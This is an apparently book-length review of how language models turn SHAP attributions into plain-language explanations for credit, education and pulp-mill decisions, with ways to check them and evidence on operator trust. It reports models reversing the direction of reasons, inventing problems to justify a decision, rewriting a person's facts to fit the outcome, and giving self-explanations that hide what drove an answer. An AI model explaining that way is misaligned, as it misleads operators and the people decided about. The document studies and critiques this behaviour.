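- Sign accuracy is the share of inputs whose stated direction of influence is correct.
- Rank accuracy is the share of the most important inputs that the narrative puts in the correct place in the order.

All three have the same form:

accuracy = correct statements / (inputs scored − inputs for which the narrative states nothing)

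An input that the narrative leaves out therefore does not lower the score. The researchers counted omissions separately.

The digester narrative gives the correct direction for temperature and moisture but not for alkali, so its sign accuracy is 67%. It lists the three inputs in the correct order, so its rank accuracy is 100%. It gives no figures for the inputs, so value accuracy can't be scored unless the checker counts words such as "low". None of these measures covers the phrase "so less lignin is dissolving", a causal claim about the vessel that the attributions do not support. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about this kind of addition, as well as omissions and over-interpretation, when language models put computed explanations into words.

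The results below are averages over the four datasets, in per cent.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

The language models copied figures fairly reliably. They differed far more in how often they got the direction of a reason right, and the two small models reversed about a quarter of their reasons. A reader who checked the numbers in one of these texts against the screen would usually find them correct and could easily conclude that the reasons were too.

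In 86% of the sign errors, the language model cited something that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. The small models did this with more than half of the favourable inputs they described, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%.

Even in the best result, if 1.4% of directions are wrong and each narrative gives three, up to one narrative in 24 will contain a reversed reason. At that rate, a control room display that showed a new narrative every hour would give a reversed reason about once a day. The actual rate in plant operation is unknown, because the study covers credit, education and employment, and nobody has published comparable figures for plants. Language models' training data probably contains far more about loans than about digesters. This could lead to fewer reversals if the models have weaker expectations about alkali, or more if they interpret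 the readings less accurately.

Van den Bulck and colleagues expect accuracy to improve as language models do. They also note that organisations worried about data protection may prefer small models that run on their own computers, but these did worst. A mill that wanted to keep its process data on site would face the same choice.

### Why the language models reversed the signs

The researchers read the faulty narratives and found two causes. One is that the language model writes what would usually be expected instead of what was computed. In the Saudi employee data, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that a person would leave. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini wrote that it raised the risk, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This argument is sensible, but it did not describe how the prediction model worked.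 In the German data, having no checking account counted in applicants' favour, which is perhaps surprising, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly.

The digester narrative fits this pattern. The language model was given the −0.6 but wrote what the chemistry would suggest. This kind of error is most likely when a computed sign is surprising, so the narrative tends to fail in the cases where an operator would learn most from an accurate one.

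The other cause is that the language model invents reasons to support the decision. For a third of the students, the three largest SHAP values all lowered the predicted risk of failing. The researchers had set the threshold for remedial classes at a 10% risk, so a student could be assigned to these classes even when the main factors were favourable. The explanations from Ministral 14B and Mistral Large cited problems anyway. Some students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

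GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. In explanations to employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might indicate a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced their actual answer with the most common answer among employees who had received a favourable decision, and changed the argument to match.

A language model can explain a plant recommendation falsely if it isn't given the real reason for it. Suppose a pulp mill lowered its Kappa target from 28 to 26 and the software forecast 27. The forecast is below the average of 28, so every reading's attribution might be negative. The software would still recommend more heat, because 27 is above the new target. A language model given only the readings and their attributions, and asked to explain the advice, might well describe a harmless reading as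 a problem.

These errors are more common for some groups than others. The study tested whether narratives differ between social groups, and GPT-4o mini gave the correct sign for the most important input in 37% of cases for women and 70% for men. Women more often had one to five years of experience, which GPT-4o mini misdescribed. Telling the language model that a young employee was older made almost no difference, which showed that the error depended on work history rather than the stated age.

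At a mill, errors would similarly cluster in particular conditions, such as shifts with a low alkali charge. A team that tested fifty narratives from ordinary shifts might find no errors and then install software in the control room that failed every time the charge was low.

### One audited loan decision

Pratama and Tseng (August 2026) examined one narrative from their own system. They gave Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, the borrower's details and the four main drivers with their signs, and asked for two or three sentences. They set the model to choose the most probable next word each time, so that the same prompt would always give the same text.

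The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year, and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predicted chance of default was 94%. The language model Phi-2 wrote that the risk was high because of the borrower's age, income and home ownership status, and that the purpose of the loan raised it further.

The attributions showed that renting had raised the risk, as the narrative implied, but that age, income and the venture purpose had all lowered it. The narrative therefore reversed the effects of three of the four factors it named. (In their introduction, Pratama and Tseng describe these factors as drivers the language model "was given", but age was not among the four drivers in the prompt.) The narrative also left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution and is the obvious reason to worry about someone borrowing a full year's income.

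Pratama and Tseng offer two explanations for the reversals. They point out that the sign of the income attribution varies between applicants, with the more common sign appearing in only 53% of cases. This variation does not make the sign unreliable for any one applicant, because income could well raise the predicted risk for one person and lower it for another, depending on the size of the loan, and the attribution could be right for both.

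Their other explanation is that the language model's learned associations about lending overrode the figures. This fits the venture purpose, since most people consider new businesses risky. It does not fit income, because a model that associated high income with lower risk would have got the direction right. The reversed income looks more like the invented reasons in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, where the language model had access to the unfavourable decision and misstated the facts to match it.

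The case disproves a claim in an earlier draft of the paper, where Pratama and Tseng wrote that the narratives accurately reflected the attributions. It also shows that a language model can write an unfaithful narrative even when it is given the main drivers and randomness is removed from its choice of words, since removing the randomness only made the mistake repeatable.

But one case is not enough to estimate how often the explanations fail. Even if Pratama and Tseng had picked the applicant at random, one failure in one attempt would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. They used the worked example that came with their software, and running it again would produce the same text. To estimate the rate, they would need to generate and score narratives for a representative sample of applicants, and they propose doing so for several hundred.

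### When a language model explains its own advice

In all these cases the attributions had been computed, so anyone could compare them with the narrative and find the error. A mill could also skip the forecasting model, give the readings straight to a language model and ask it what to do. Suppose it recommends raising the temperature by 2 °C "because the alkali is low". The operator can check that the alkali is low, but has no computed result to show whether the low alkali led to the recommendation. Researchers call a model's account of its own output a self-explanation.

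Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its own answers. The model produces an explanation the same way it produces an answer, without a record of how it arrived at that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the two are hard to separate. And language models tend to agree with the user and to write coherent justifications even for wrong answers.

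Experiments have found factors that affected a decision but never appeared in the explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (February 2026) used a language model to suggest characteristics that might influence a decision, then varied them in the input and tested whether the decisions changed. Across seven language models and three decision tasks, it found effects of gender and race in hiring, which people had already found by hand, and new ones such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. The models' written reasoning did not mention these factors, so every statement in such an explanation can be true while the explanation still omits what changed the decision.

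A stated reason can also be false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small language models to choose between short profiles and say what was missing from one they had rejected. In a pilot with three models, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one case, a model had ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When he added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

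The overall results were less clear. With three of the models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Three other models did not show this effect, though that test may have been too small to detect it. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. So a model's stated reason sometimes matters to its choice, but a changed choice does not prove that the reason was responsible.

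Mayne, Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence for self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026). They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the language model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from medical and business datasets. The cases in each pair differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain.

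Each test had four steps:

1. The language model answered the first case and explained its answer.
2. Another language model, acting as the observer, saw the answer without the explanation and predicted the answer to the second case.
3. The observer predicted again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first language model answered the second case, which showed whether the predictions were right.

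The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of an observer's mistakes that explanations eliminate. If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37% and averaging about a third for the best models.

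Part of this benefit could come from any sensible account of the case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different language model that had given the same answer. The benefit fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family). The researchers take this drop, which was consistent across five families of models, as evidence that language models have some knowledge of their own workings that an outsider lacks. But most of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. At a digester, much of what the operator learned from a self-explanation might likewise be general knowledge about cooking pulp.

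Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who relied on its clear, principled explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

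Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to improve with size in two families of open models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but found no clear trend among commercial models. The two tests measure different abilities, since a model can identify one change that would alter its answer without being able to describe what drove that answer.

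Herrewijnen and colleagues object to many tests of this type because language models can change their answers for trivial reasons, such as a missing comma. Mayne and colleagues used real cases instead of artificial edits in their main test, but this did not remove the inconsistency. For one model, Qwen3-32B, they calculated that even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 78%, because the model did not always answer the same question in the same way.

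The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible, because an explanation can omit a factor such as gender and still mention enough of the others to improve predictions on average. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety is critical. For the digester operator, a self-explanation that mentions low alkali may be a fair hint that the language model would respond differently to a normal alkali charge. It is much weaker evidence that low alkali was the reason for today's advice, and no evidence that more heat will lower Kappa.

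## Checking an explanation against the data before it is shown

When a language model puts attributions into words, software can check the text before it reaches the operator by comparing every claim about the forecast with a computed result. This check isn't possible when the model explains its own advice, because there is no computed result to compare the explanation with.

Many developers rely on the prompt instead of checking the explanation. Pratama and Tseng gave their language model only a few main drivers and told it to avoid numerals, but their system did not check the finished text. They conclude that such limits are necessary but not enough. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software for finding money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. The software prompts a language model to name the inputs behind each warning sign, and people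 review the texts periodically. A review may show that the prompt needs changing, but by then someone may have acted on a false reason.

### The checking procedure

Software can check a narrative in six steps:

1. Extract every claim. For each input in the text, record the stated reading, whether it raised or lowered the forecast, and its place in the order of importance. A second language model usually does this, without access to the correct answers.
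2. Compare each value, sign and rank with the computed result. Ordinary code can do this. If the text gives no figure for a reading, mark the value as unchecked.
3. Confirm that the baseline and the contributions add up to the forecast.
4. Trace every number to a sensor record, a computed result or a document.
5. Reject causal wording that the method does not support. An attribution supports "the low temperature raised the forecast" but not "the low temperature raised Kappa". *CredWise* (2026), which describes a system for assessing credit risk, draws the same line and treats SHAP values as evidence about the model, not as causal claims about borrowers.
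6. If a check fails, send the text back for revision. If it still fails after two revisions, show a template filled in with the computed results.

The software has to store the attributions with the text. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues recalculated SHAP values for the same patient 30 times, the results were very similar but not identical, so they compared each narrative with the values from its own run.

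Adding up the contributions shows whether an input has dropped out or the attributions belong to an earlier forecast, but it doesn't show whether the baseline was sensible. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point about credit scores, where contributions can account exactly for the difference between an applicant and a badly chosen reference group.

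A template is a safe fallback because its wording follows fixed rules. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which explains image-recognition models, builds all its sentences from templates to keep them faithful to the Shapley values. Pratama and Tseng recommend a fixed template for narratives that fail the check.

### The digester narrative

The table shows the results for the invented digester's narrative.

| Claim in the text | Stored result | Outcome |
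|---|---|---|
| Kappa is heading for 32 | Forecast of 32.0 | Pass |
| This is about 4 above an average shift | 32.0 − 28.0 = 4.0 | Pass |
| The cook is slightly cool, which raised the forecast | 161 °C, usually 162–166 °C; +2.4 | Pass |
| The chips are wetter than usual, which raised the forecast | 54%, usually 45–52%; +1.9 | Pass |
| Less lignin is dissolving | None | Reject: causal claim about the vessel |
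| The alkali charge is low | 18.2%, usually 18.5–20.5% | Pass |
| The low charge is adding to the rise | −0.6 | Fail: wrong sign |

The order of the inputs is correct, and the stored contributions add up: 28.0 + 2.4 + 1.9 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 32.0. This sum can't reveal the false claim about alkali, because the text gives no figure for alkali's contribution. If the text had given it as +0.6, the figures in the text would have added up to 33.2 instead of 32.0, an obvious mismatch. Requiring figures in the text therefore makes the explanation easier to check.

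The quickest correction would be "the low alkali charge lowered the forecast". That would pass every check, but an operator might overlook it or take it as a reason to cut the alkali further. The mill therefore needs a table, written by its engineers, of how each input normally affects Kappa. When a computed sign contradicts the table, the software adds a warning. It should still show the forecast, since a surprising sign is sometimes right.

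The corrected text for the invented case is:

*Kappa forecast: 32.0, compared with 28.0 on an average shift. The cooking temperature (161 °C, usually 162–166 °C) raised the forecast by 2.4, and chip moisture (54%, usually 45–52%) raised it by 1.9. Residence time added 0.3.*

*Use this forecast with care. The alkali charge is low (18.2%, usually 18.5–20.5%), and the model treats this as lowering Kappa, by 0.6. In normal practice low alkali raises Kappa, so the result may be higher than 32. Check why the charge is low.*

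*The software has not estimated the effect of raising the temperature by 2 °C.*

The statement about normal practice comes from the engineers, not the attributions, so it appears in the warning, separate from the reasons for the forecast.

### Correcting the text automatically

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, March 2026) describes an automated cycle of checking and revising. A language model called the narrator writes the text. An evaluator extracts the rank, sign and value of each input, and ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table. In some versions, a critic then gives the narrator a correction for each error, such as changing a positive influence to a negative one.

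About 30 of the 100 initial narratives about students, footballers, borrowers and patients contained an error. Each narrative covered four inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and only a list of errors as feedback, the number of faulty narratives fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The table shows how many remained faulty after two revisions for each language model.

| Language model | List of errors only | With a critic's instructions | With a critic and advice on style |
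|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

The evaluator's messages identified the input and the type of error but not the correct answer. Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the answer in the original prompt, while the other three models did much better with a critic. Without a critic, DeepSeek still had 14 faulty narratives, 10 of which He and Martens attribute to unclear feedback.

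The critic's instructions could also be too narrow. One text listed the four inputs in the correct order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The evaluator reported a ranking error. The critic's instructions were to move sentences that were already in the right place and change nothing else, and the narrator left the text unchanged.

Advice on style introduced errors. Another language model, which judged only how well the text flowed, suggested grouping the favourable factors together or reversing an influence that seemed odd. With Mistral and Llama, more narratives were faulty after two revisions than at the start. If a mill wants smoother prose, the faithfulness check has to come last.

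The gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers started from the worst of four sets of narratives to leave room for improvement, and they measured progress with the same evaluator that gave the feedback, so any error it missed counted as a success. The evaluator also did not check the reasons that the narrator invented for an input's effect. One narrative about a football match attributed a team's 22 fouls to a lack of discipline, which the SHAP table could not show, but He and Martens still class it as arguably faithful.

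Longer explanations were harder to correct. When the explanations covered eight inputs instead of four, accuracy after two revisions was lower for all five language models, though the difference was tiny for DeepSeek.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker can reject a correct explanation, which then has to be revised or replaced with a template. It can also miss an error, in which case the operator sees a false reason on the screen.

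He and Martens let the cycle run for up to nine revisions and found little improvement after the second for most language models. At the end, the evaluators still marked 27 narratives as faulty across the five language models, but in 23 of these the evaluator had misread an arguably correct text. Vague wording usually caused the misreading. If one factor "slightly" improved a team's chances and another gave a "minor" boost, even a careful reader might not know which mattered more. Some revised texts avoided the problem by calling a factor "the second most impactful".

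When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand, they found errors in six: three in values, one in a sign, one in the choice of the three main inputs, and one missed probability. They used an extractor from a different company than any of the narrators because language models tend to favour text from their own family. The extractor was not given the correct answers, so it could not copy them.

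The checker got one sign wrong in 100 narratives with three main inputs each, or about one in 300. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best narrator in that study for signs, got roughly four in 300 wrong. If both rates held at a mill, about one in five reported sign errors would be the checker's own mistake. A single error is too few to estimate the checker's error rate reliably, but because the checker does make mistakes, a growing share of the errors it reports will be false as narrators improve.

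Missed errors are harder to count, because someone has to reread the texts that passed. Both teams rely on an earlier validation that found no missed errors. A mill could test for them directly by taking correct narratives, reversing one reason in each, and counting how many the checker catches. Even if the checker caught all 100 of 100 planted errors, it might still miss up to about 3% of such errors.

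He and Martens also had five different language models extract the claims and took the majority answer. Overall accuracy rose in 19 of 25 combinations and fell in five. Three of those five drops involved DeepSeek, which was the best at reading difficult texts and lost accuracy when weaker models outvoted it. With Claude as the narrator, 18 misreadings remained after the vote, and in four of them all five models were wrong.

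The score also depends on how missing figures are treated. He and Martens count a reading as correct if the text gives no figure for it, whereas Van den Bulck and colleagues leave it out of the score. Under the first rule, the original digester narrative would get full marks for its readings even though it gives no figures for them. The procedure therefore marks claims without figures as unchecked.

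### Linking claims to records and documents

A link lets the operator repeat the check. A link from a reading should open the sensor record at the time of that reading, with the tag and unit. A link from a statement such as "low alkali raises Kappa" should open the relevant section of the mill's manual. CredWise similarly searches a lending policy document for relevant sections and returns each with its source. It also keeps results from database queries separate from the model's prediction.

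A cited source may exist but not support the claim. Suppose the warning about alkali linked to a section of the manual on maintaining the alkali pump. That section mentions alkali but not Kappa. Searching for similar wording won't reliably prevent this, because "low alkali raises Kappa" and "low alkali lowers Kappa" share nearly all their words. A person or a separate program has to read the passage and decide whether it states the claim and applies to this vessel.

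*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, February 2026) tested how people use detailed links between an answer and its sources. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts that a language model wrote about four papers on Mars exploration. While editing, they could question a language model about the papers. For one draft, its answers had ordinary citations that opened the source passage. For the other, the software broke the answers and the papers into separate claims, matched them, and showed which of the answer's claims had no support and which relevant claims it had left out.

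Participants trusted the language model less with the detailed links than with ordinary citations, rating it 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22, and found the detailed version less usable. But they kept about as much of the drafts, averaging 0.75 with the detailed links and 0.73 with ordinary citations on a scale where 1 means no edits. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Over half the participants mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes for each draft, and answers to new questions took around 90 seconds to appear. One participant wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The editing measure counts changed words, so it does not show whether people removed errors. Some participants may have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to flag any problems. The researchers also excluded 12 people who had finished the study,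 some of them because delays had kept them from using the links.

An operator may have little time to check sources during a shift, so the software should check each claim against its sources and withhold any that fails. Links to the sources are still useful to an operator who doubts a particular statement and to engineers who investigate afterwards.

The label "unsupported" can be ambiguous too. PaperTrail's users could not easily tell whether the language model had made a mistake or the collection lacked the right paper. At a mill with an incomplete set of manuals, the software should distinguish "no source found" from "the source contradicts this".

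### A text can pass while the advice is wrong

In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (August 2026) show that a correct explanation may reveal little about the quality of the advice. They trained a small language model to estimate how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college, recommend whether the student should take it, and explain why. The model learned from a statistical model's estimates and another language model's explanations.

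Their audit has four layers:

- The contributions must add up, each cited characteristic must appear with its value and contribution, and every number must be traceable.
- The cited characteristics must be the ones that influenced the estimate.
- The recommendation must match the correct one, or the statistical model's where nobody knows the correct one.
- The audit measures how often the software recommends the course to students whom it would harm.

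One student's estimated benefit of 0.2150 consisted of the average benefit of 0.2289, five contributions that raised or lowered it, and an unexplained 0.0201. The audit requires the record to show the unexplained part so that it is not attributed to a named characteristic. The language model that wrote the training explanations had to choose its general remarks about a characteristic from a fixed list, which included phrases such as "lower socioeconomic status is associated with larger benefits". The researchers had derived these phrases from the statistical model, which left the language model little room to invent mechanisms.

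In a test on 1,834 students, 98.8% of the explanations passed the text checks. The rest had minor errors, such as a direction word that did not match the sign of a small contribution. But the statistical model had advised 34 students against the course, and the small language model recommended it to all 34. The two models agreed in 98.1% of cases, the same rate a program would achieve by always recommending the course.

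Nobody knows the true effect of the course on a real student, so Pan and colleagues also created artificial students with known effects. In one version, about 97% would benefit from the course. When the language model learned from a realistic statistical model, 99.8% of its explanations contained only values that matched its own calculation. But the language model recommended the course to every student in the group that the course would clearly harm. Most of this error came from the statistical model, which had already recommended the course to 93% of them.

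The corrected digester text has the same limit. It matches the computation, but in the invented case the forecast of 32 is 2.4 too low if a failing pump has reduced the alkali. The warning helps only because the engineers' table contains knowledge that the model lacks. The warning would not catch an effect with the right sign but the wrong size.

### Testing the model against the plant

Comparing past forecasts with laboratory measurements of Kappa would not reveal the invented model's error on ordinary shifts, because a low alkali charge on those shifts does mean easy wood. The error appears only when the charge falls for another reason, so engineers should examine unusual shifts separately, even if they have only a few.

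They can also test the model on simulated data, as Pan and colleagues did. A simulated mill with a known alkali effect and two unrecorded kinds of wood would show whether this training method recovers the effect or reverses it. Pan and colleagues also compared their recommendations with the rule of always giving the most common advice. If a mill's software can't beat that rule, its overall accuracy means little.

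Other tests examine the model's behavior. Pratama and Tseng checked whether their credit model's predicted probabilities matched actual default rates, whether its predictions stayed stable when inputs changed slightly, whether similar cases received similar explanations, and whether results differed between groups. The model ranked applicants well but failed three of the four tests, including the first two, by the researchers' own standards.

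The best evidence on the alkali effect would come from a planned trial in which staff raised the charge by half a point with only one kind of wood in the vessel. In this invented case, the model predicts a rise of 0.25, but the true effect is a fall of 0.75. Normal variation could hide that difference of 1.0 in a single trial, so staff would probably have to repeat the trial several times.

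## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation can pass every check and still not improve an operator's decisions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare the decisions operators make with and without the explanation, and include cases where the software's recommendation is wrong.

Many studies measure something easier to assess than the quality of decisions, such as how much people say they trust the software. Stated trust and confidence can rise even when decisions do not improve. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built software that recommends insulin doses and explains them. With its help, junior clinicians chose more accurate doses, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups said they felt more confident, so from a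 questionnaire alone the software would have seemed to help everyone.

Other studies count how often people accept the advice. Acceptance rises when operators recognise more good advice, but it also rises when they stop checking. Lower acceptance can be a good result, as in Project Bluebird, where the displays showed air traffic controllers how clumsy the software agents were.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and false trust

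A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Researchers combine them into several rates:

- Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept.
- Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that they reject.
- False trust, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define it, is the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong.

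Suppose the software at the fictional mill makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. The mill counts its operators' decisions on these cases without explanations, then on 100 similar cases with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 78 |
| Right advice rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 4 |
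| Total accepted | 82 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 2.5% |
| False trust | 12% | 17% |

Acceptance rises from 82 to 94, but the number of correct decisions stays at 82, because the operators accept six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones. A project team might well report the rise in acceptance as a success.

The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If accepting wrong advice costs the mill €5,000 each time and rejecting right advice costs €1,000, the operators' mistakes cost €58,000 in total without explanations and €82,000 with them.

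The number of correct decisions also depends on how often the software is right. An operator who accepted every recommendation without evaluating it would make 80 correct decisions out of 100 here. If the software were right only half the time and the operators kept the same habits, they would make 70 correct decisions without explanations and about 59 with them.

A better measure of judgement is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Without explanations, the operators accept 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, a gap of 40 points. With explanations, the gap shrinks to 17.5 points, so they are much worse at telling right advice from wrong.

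All these figures count any rejection of wrong advice as correct. But an operator who rejects wrong advice may then do something worse, so a test should also record what the operator does instead.

### One-sided and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues studied people who could not easily check an answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves.

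Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. The researchers divided 125 people into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before giving its answer
- a summary of that trace
- a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was right
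- a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against it

The table gives the results in per cent.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
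| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

Participants who read two-sided explanations accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 46.9%, compared with 58.0% for those who read one-sided explanations. Those who read two-sided explanations also accepted more right answers than participants who saw no explanation.

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the results in this table do not support this. By their own definition, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%. In a footnote, they attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limits.

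They also describe these explanations as persuasive but not informative. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6. The gap between the two rates grew from 6 points with no explanation to 16 with one-sided explanations. The gap was 21 points with reasoning traces and also 21 with two-sided explanations.

The researchers also calculated a combined score, F₀.₅, for situations where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. They report 0.606 for two-sided explanations and 0.589 for traces. But applying their formula to the figures in the same table gives 0.608 for traces, so the two were about equal on this measure too.

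Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point difference between two-sided explanations and no explanation could easily be due to chance. The experiment is a good reason to test two-sided explanations on operators before deciding whether to install them.

Unlike these participants, operators know their process, can look at other readings, and seldom work with software that is wrong half the time. Participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with a two-sided one. There were probably few such participants, since the researchers had chosen problems most could not solve, but the result suggests that arguments on both sides might make people doubt an answer they already know. An operator facing a fault they have never seen, with no time to investigate, is closer to the students' position.

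### Empty and misleading reasons

In this experiment, one language model, DeepSeek R1, produced the answers and another, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations, so the explanations did not describe how R1 had reached its answers. Participants still rated 83.0% of these explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces that R1 itself generated.

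Participants judged answers less accurately when they rated the accompanying trace as helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Part of the difference arose because most of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, so rejecting them was usually correct.

Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and others in which people who saw each answer on its own rated those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. An operator on shift also sees a single explanation, with nothing to compare it to.

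In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations to see whether readers would notice. Each of 800 online participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with an explanation. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

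Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. 15.5% of participants also reported errors in sound explanations. Missing steps were the most common fault in explanations that AI models had written without interference. Operators at the invented digester might therefore be more likely to notice a narrative that misstates the effect of alkali than one that leaves alkali out.

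Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "obvious", made people less likely to report an error. It hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

Park and colleagues also found that people who trusted the system more were less likely to report errors, and they suggest that people scrutinize a verdict less when they agree with it. But reporting an error could equally have led participants to give a lower trust rating, since they answered the question about errors first. Moral verdicts are also harder to check than a Kappa forecast, so the detection rates may not apply to plant operators.

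The insulin software shows how trying to improve explanations can make them misleading. He and colleagues used medical knowledge to constrain how the attributions were calculated, pulling them towards what doctors expect. Experts then rated the explanations as more correct, but they were judging them against medical knowledge, not the dosing model. A similar constraint at the invented digester would hide the sign that the model had learned the effect of alkali backwards.

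### Air traffic controllers with a heat map

Experiments with working professionals are fewer and usually smaller. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 trainees at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. In a simulator, software proposed ways to keep aircraft apart.

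One display showed only the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other added a heat map of the routes the software had tried. Green marked where an aircraft could safely go, and red marked where it would come within 7 nautical miles of another. When the software proposed a right turn, a controller could use the map to see whether the aircraft could turn left instead.

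With the heat map, participants' mental workload, estimated from electrical activity in the brain, was slightly lower (p = 0.034), and they were more willing to use the software (p = 0.048). The heat map did not significantly affect a second brain-based index or participants' opinion of how the tool would affect their work. The usual correction for testing four measures would require a p-value below 0.0125, so both positive results are weak.

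In interviews, the experienced controllers favoured the display without the heat map. They warned that the map could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants, especially the trainees, also said that they sometimes doubted their own solution when shown a different proposal.

The researchers did not measure whether the heat map helped the controllers accept good proposals and reject bad ones, so the lower workload is hard to interpret. The map may have made the proposals easier to check, or the controllers may have checked them less.

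### Decision support in a chemical control room

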